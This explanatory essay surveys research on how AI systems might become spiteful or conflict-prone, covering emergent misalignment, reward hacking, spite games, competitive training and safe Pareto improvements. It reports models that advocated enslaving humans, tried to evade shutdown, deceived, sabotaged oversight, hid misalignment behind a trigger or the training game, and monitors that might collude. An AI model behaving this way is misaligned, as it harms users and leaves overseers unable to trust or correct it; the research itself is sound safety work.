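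The best-known evidence comes from experiments with fine-tuning, or further training on a comparatively small set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues, including researchers from the Center on Long-Term Risk, used 6,000 coding requests to fine-tune models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The resulting models also said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively when asked questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases.

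The apparent purpose of the code seems to matter. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broader misalignment did not appear. The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. That model was misaligned only with the trigger, so a test without it would have missed the misalignment.

Later experiments produced similar effects with other data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training the small open model OLMo 3 7B on wrong advice about cars, careers or education raised its rate of misaligned answers from less than 5% to more than 40%. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of prompts outside those subjects. Harmless training examples can also have this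 effect. In another experiment, which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its research, 15.9% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after it learned to express unpopular tastes in music and architecture.

*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues, studies reward hacking, which is closer to what happens in ordinary training. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Taylor's team collected over a thousand examples of it and fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen3 models on them. The tasks were harmless, such as writing poems and simple functions, but after fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to evade shutdown.

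Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other important features related to sarcasm. This supports CLR's view that narrow training can bring out a whole character that the model had already learned from its training text.

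However, a model that plays a villain may not have a lasting wish to hurt anyone. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or if it promotes anything illegal or unethical. A suggestion to rob a bank therefore counts as much as a wish to enslave humanity. Most of their 44 test questions ask for advice or opinions, and none puts the model in a dispute with a rival. The bad behaviour is also inconsistent, since all of the models that Betley's team fine-tuned sometimes acted aligned. Training on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment on the main test to 0.1%, though some bad behaviours on a broader set of questions did not disappear completely.

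In the OpenAI team's experiments, reward hacking on real coding problems produced no broad misalignment on the main test, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. Both behaviors could make conflict more likely, even though neither is spite, because other parties would have less reason to trust the model's promises.

A direct test of spite must let a model give up something of its own to make a rival worse off. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya et al., 2025) tested eight language models this way. Each model chose among options that gave points to itself and to another model, then could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind and what the other had supposedly picked. In one version, the options gave the model and its rival 5 and 7 points, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, or −1 and −6. A model that maximizes only its own points should take the first option. If it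 instead maximizes its own points minus a fraction of its rival's, the second option beats the first when that fraction is above one sixth, and the last option is best when it is above three quarters.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 consistently chose the option that lost them one point and took six from their rival, and justified their choices on ethical grounds. Llama 4 Maverick went further and accepted losses to impose large penalties on its opponent. In another version of the game, a Qwen3 model gave up four points to lower its rival's score after the rival made an aggressive move. But the models knew that they were being evaluated alongside a competitor, and the researchers told them who was leading, so they may have concluded that the aim was to win. To distinguish spite from ordinary competitiveness, researchers would have to make clear to a model that finishing ahead earns it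 nothing, and then test whether it still gives up points to make its rival worse off.

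## Would alignment prevent conflict, and what can be done if it fails?

An AI that learns spite its developers did not want is misaligned, so work on preventing such spite is alignment research aimed at one kind of failure. The same is true of several other causes of conflict. This raises the questions of whether alignment alone would prevent conflict, and whether anything else could help if alignment fails.

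### The case for solving alignment first

An aligned AI tries to do what its overseers want, and few overseers want a destructive war. Before doing anything irreversible, such an AI should check that it has understood their wishes. If it isn't sure how bad they would consider a conflict, or what they would give up to avoid one, it can ask them.

Aligned AIs could also take over the research on conflict. Once they can do technical work much faster than people, they might quickly answer bargaining questions that would take a human researcher years. If so, it would make sense to work on alignment now and leave most of the bargaining theory for later.

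Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni accept part of this argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022). They recommend putting off questions that can wait until AI assistants can help with them, and studying how overseers should use those assistants to avoid conflict. But AI systems might become misaligned beyond correction before they can help much, and early systems might make commitments that later research cannot undo.

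It may also be hard to know when to trust the assistants. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about one class of bargaining strategies, even when given a lot of context. DiGiovanni thinks they may improve quickly, but conceptual arguments are often hard to check, so a plausible-sounding mistake could go unnoticed.

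### How aligned AIs could still fight

The 2022 argument is about unendorsed conflict, which results from a series of AI decisions that none of the AIs' human principals would approve on reflection. If a government knowingly orders its AI to start an unjustified war, the problem is the government's motives. Clifton and co-authors also consider what the principals would have approved when they deployed the AI, because otherwise an AI could make a war "endorsed" by gradually changing its overseers' minds.

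Aligned AIs can start an unendorsed conflict only if two things go wrong together. An AI must lack an ability it needs for cooperation or misunderstand what its overseers want in a dispute, and consultation must fail to prevent the resulting mistake.

An AI might lack a way to prove its strength or make a believable promise. Developers could settle on an architecture that rules out such an ability long before any dispute arises, and once one does, it may be too late for the AI to ask for a different architecture. An AI could also misunderstand how bad its overseers would consider a particular war, or how they would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem. Human negotiators often overestimate how much one side's gain must come at the other's expense, and an AI that learns from them could copy the error.

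Consultation could fail because the AI has unintentionally corrupted its overseers' preferences, so they approve something they would once have rejected. It could also fail because a catastrophe has left them unable to step in. If the catastrophe is a war between AIs, the overseers' inability to step in explains how the war could get worse but not how it started. Speed is a simpler reason. The essay *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AIs would act on their users' conflicting intentions much too fast for existing human methods of settling disputes to keep up.

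These scenarios show that unendorsed conflict is possible, but Clifton and co-authors do not estimate how likely it is. An AI that is good at recognising its own uncertainty would avoid many of these scenarios by asking its overseers early, while they still have time to think.

A more basic limit of alignment is that people want different things. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning AI agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge. The actors may fully endorse such a conflict, so better alignment could make their AIs more effective at fighting it.

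Even AIs with the same goal can fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which require drivers to move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which require them to move left. On the same simulated road, the two models blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the fine-tuning. The experiment is very simple, but both fine-tuned models were doing what they had been trained to do.

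### Rewarding AIs for beating each other

If alignment fails, developers will probably have little control over how an AI bargains. Clifton and co-authors think developers might still influence coarser traits, such as whether the AI wants to hurt its rivals. An AI that protects its goals might then keep these traits even as it becomes more capable.

In the SmartVault thought experiment, an AI guards a vault and a "reporter" tells humans whether the vault's contents are safe. Developers may be unable to tell whether a reporter has learned to tell the truth or only to say what humans will approve of. Now suppose they train two reporters together and repeatedly keep the one with the higher score. A reporter can then win by lowering its rival's score.

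Suppose each reporter starts with 10 points. It can improve its own reports and gain 1 point, or sabotage its rival, in which case it loses 1 point and the rival loses 3.

| Choices | First reporter | Second reporter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both improve | 11 | 11 |
| First sabotages, second improves | 9 | 8 |
| Both sabotage | 6 | 6 |

If developers reward each reporter for its own score, improving always earns it 2 points more than sabotage. But if they keep only the higher scorer, a saboteur beats an improver by 9 to 8, and training could end with both reporters sabotaging and scoring 6 each. The winner behaves as if it were maximising r₁ − c × r₂, where r₁ is its own score, r₂ is its rival's, and c is the weight it gives to lowering the rival's score. With these numbers, sabotage is the better choice under this formula when c is above two thirds.

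A reporter may come to care about something other than the score, such as being truthful or seeming truthful. Whatever it cares about instead, competition still favours a reporter that also wants its rival to do badly by a similar measure. Developers can therefore remove this pressure towards spite without knowing what else the AI will want.

In games where the scores always add up to the same total K, selfish and spiteful players have the same best strategy. Since r₂ = K − r₁, the spiteful goal r₁ − c × r₂ becomes (1 + c) × r₁ − cK, which is highest when r₁ is highest. Good play therefore doesn't reveal which kind of player training has produced. The difference would appear only in other situations, where the player could give up something to make a rival worse off.

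### Would the influence last?

The SmartVault argument works only if the trait forms early enough. An AI may detect that it is in training and start behaving well just to get through it, which researchers call playing the training game. After that, changing the rewards may change its behaviour without changing its goals.

Macé and colleagues consider two ways an AI's goals might form. If the order of training matters a lot, early habits may harden into a final goal, and developers would have to predict both the habits and the resulting goal. If the order matters little, the final goal depends on which goals the reward favours and which ones the model learns most easily. Less competitive rewards could still help, but only if the model doesn't tend to behave well while hiding a different goal.

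An AI's lack of spite must also survive later training. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes an Anthropic paper on models that learned to exploit flaws in real coding tasks. Some of the models' misalignment persisted after safety training, even though they behaved well in chat-like tests. This suggests that bad traits can outlast attempts to remove them, but it doesn't show that an AI without spite will stay that way, since a later round of competitive training could introduce spite.

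Finally, spite towards a training partner must extend to new rivals. Clifton and co-authors think this is more likely if an AI trains in several competitive environments, because learning to "work out what the other side wants and prevent it" may be simpler than learning a separate target for each environment. If an AI learns to hinder only one partner, removing the competitive reward might barely change how it treats strangers.

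The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks that they could cheat on. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated in quite different environments, but neither showed the extreme misalignment that earlier studies had found.

Researchers have also trained language models against each other in social dilemmas. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), initially cooperative models became opportunistic after ordinary reinforcement learning and could exploit even advanced commercial models. This behavior is selfish, but it doesn't require any wish to hurt the other player. An algorithm that accounts for how an opponent learns made the models more cooperative and harder to exploit.

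The most direct test would be to train a model on constant-sum games and then check whether it is spiteful elsewhere. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) that it had done such a study, but it had not published the study by then. Its list of research outputs still had no paper on the subject in late 2026, so a central step in the argument lacks public evidence.

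Macé and colleagues suggest some fairly easy precautions. Developers could reward models for their own results instead of their rank against others, replace zero-sum games where other tasks teach the same skills, and filter spiteful examples out of human data. But self-play in zero-sum games can improve a language model's general reasoning, so developers may be reluctant to give it up.

It may also be hard to train against spite without making an AI unable to deter attacks, since a justified punishment can look spiteful. Some harsh threats may never be carried out during training. If two AIs cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever, neither has to carry out the punishment, so training does not push them to soften it.

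### Keeping bad traits from spreading

Developers cannot always remove bad examples from training data, and CLR's persona researchers have looked for ways to keep a model trained on those examples from picking up the traits they show.

One method is inoculation prompting, which Daniel Tan and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, developers add a short instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. In a simple demonstration, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to use capitals but still answered in English afterwards.

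Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction already explains the trait, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Their method reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic also found that the method prevents the misalignment that can follow from reward hacking.

The method has drawbacks. A prompt similar to the training instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait, and the wanted trait may weaken under ordinary prompts. Rewording the instruction during training helps preserve the wanted trait but makes the unwanted one more common. A newer version instead trains the model on some clearly safe examples under ordinary prompts. When these examples made up a quarter of the training material, leakage of the unwanted trait fell to the level of a model trained on clean data,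 even though the pool of safe examples was only 5% of the data.

Another approach uses a small add-on to the model that supplies the unwanted trait during training. Developers then discard the add-on. This can deal with traits that no prompt reliably brings out. It outperformed four other methods across nine set-ups, although the size of the improvement is uncertain.

These results suggest that developers can influence which traits a model learns from flawed data, which matters if they cannot supervise every trait directly. None of them shows that inoculation would prevent spite in an AI competing with others. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says its persona team has decided to focus more narrowly on malevolent characters and plans a new agenda.

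### Safe Pareto improvements

CLR's other current agenda tries to make conflict less harmful without giving either side more bargaining power. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) asked whether people who send representatives to play a game for them could change the representatives' instructions so that everyone was guaranteed to do at least as well as before. They called such a change a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

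DiGiovanni defines a safe Pareto improvement more generally. Let p be the strategies the parties would otherwise use, and f a rule that changes them. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if every party does at least as well under f(p) as under p, for every p in some range of possible strategies. The parties don't need to know how they would have bargained, or agree on what is fair.

In the earlier example, A and B compete for a prize of 100, A wins a fight 60% of the time, and each side loses 10 by fighting. If A demands 65 and B demands 45, their demands total more than the prize, so they fight, with expected payoffs of 50 for A and 30 for B. If they had agreed beforehand to replace any war with a simulated one, they would still make the same demands and fail to agree. But the simulation would award the prize with the same odds and destroy nothing, so their expected payoffs would be 60 and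 40.

Surrogate goals, which divert threats towards something harmless, are another example. A third is a renegotiation program, an instruction to bargain as before but to look for a less destructive outcome if the talks fail. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, they still make these demands and fight for control, but without using the device.

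*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) proves that each party will prefer to use renegotiation under certain assumptions about its beliefs. Under similar assumptions, each can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. For two parties dividing a prize, this is roughly what they would get by giving in completely. Even this minimum would rule out wars that are worse than surrender, which are the wars CLR worries about most.

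### Why an AI might refuse

A safe Pareto improvement helps everyone if they bargain as they otherwise would have, but making conflict less harmful may encourage them to demand more. Suppose A can ask for 55, which B will certainly accept, or 65, which B will accept 30% of the time. If a refusal leads to war, which is worth 50 to A, asking for 65 gives A 0.3 × 65 + 0.7 × 50 = 54.5 on average, so A asks for 55. If a refusal leads only to a simulated war, which is worth 60 to A, asking for 65 gives A 0.3 × 65 + 0.7 × 60 = 61.5 on average, so A asks for 65.

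A then makes the higher demand, and B's average payoff falls from 45 to 38.5. B would have been better off refusing the simulation, although a simulated war is better for both of them than a real one.

One solution is for B to take part only if A's demands are the same as they would be if B refused. DiGiovanni calls this participation independence. But A might demand 60 whether or not B takes part, because it expected B to take part when it chose the demand. Some researchers therefore want a stricter condition, under which A's demand must be the same as if A had known in advance that B would refuse. Which condition an AI would insist on is an open question.

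An AI might also worry that opponents who reject the arrangement will bargain harder against anyone willing to use it. The 2025 proof assumes that AIs do not expect this, that they choose their programs independently, and that they can verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances. These assumptions are demanding for AIs that may barely understand each other.

The parties might also disagree about which improvement to use. A lottery that gives A a 55% chance of the prize and one that gives A a 60% chance are both better than war for both sides, but B would prefer the first. If each side insists on its favourite, they face the same bargaining problem again. The program that guarantees each side its surrender payoff avoids this by offering a set of acceptable improvements.

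DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consulting humans is impossible. A misaligned AI might abuse such an exception, so the wording would need to be very careful.

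CLR published this agenda in April 2026 after a workshop on proposals for AI companies. CLR is testing whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and building a benchmark of how well models reason about these strategies. *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals*, a notice for a CLR course, estimates that only the equivalent of about two and a half people work in the field full-time.

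### How research on conflict could do harm

Many of these proposals rely on AIs' ability to make binding commitments. But such commitments can also cause wars if two AIs commit to incompatible demands before either can check what the other has done. Each could instead promise to back down if the other has already made an incompatible demand. DiGiovanni points out, however, that each might fear the other will exploit this promise by demanding more, and so prefer an unconditional commitment. Since research on commitment could also help extortionists, CLR tries to advance cooperative commitments in particular.

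Reducing spite could also backfire, because misaligned rivals may offer worse deals to an aligned AI that seems less willing to fight out of spite. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because rivals may not be able to tell how spiteful an AI is, or may already have committed to their demands. The worry also matters less if alignment has failed, since the AI getting the worse deal would then be misaligned.

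Better cooperation between AIs carries a different risk, collusion, which Clifton and co-authors acknowledged in 2022 but did not analyse. Many proposals for keeping AI safe use some AI systems to watch others, and these proposals could fail if the systems collude. Hammond and colleagues therefore treat collusion as a separate failure from conflict. A safe Pareto improvement protects only the parties to the bargain. If two misaligned AIs use one to avoid a war, it may prevent a great deal of suffering, but it does not guarantee humans any share of what the AIs save.
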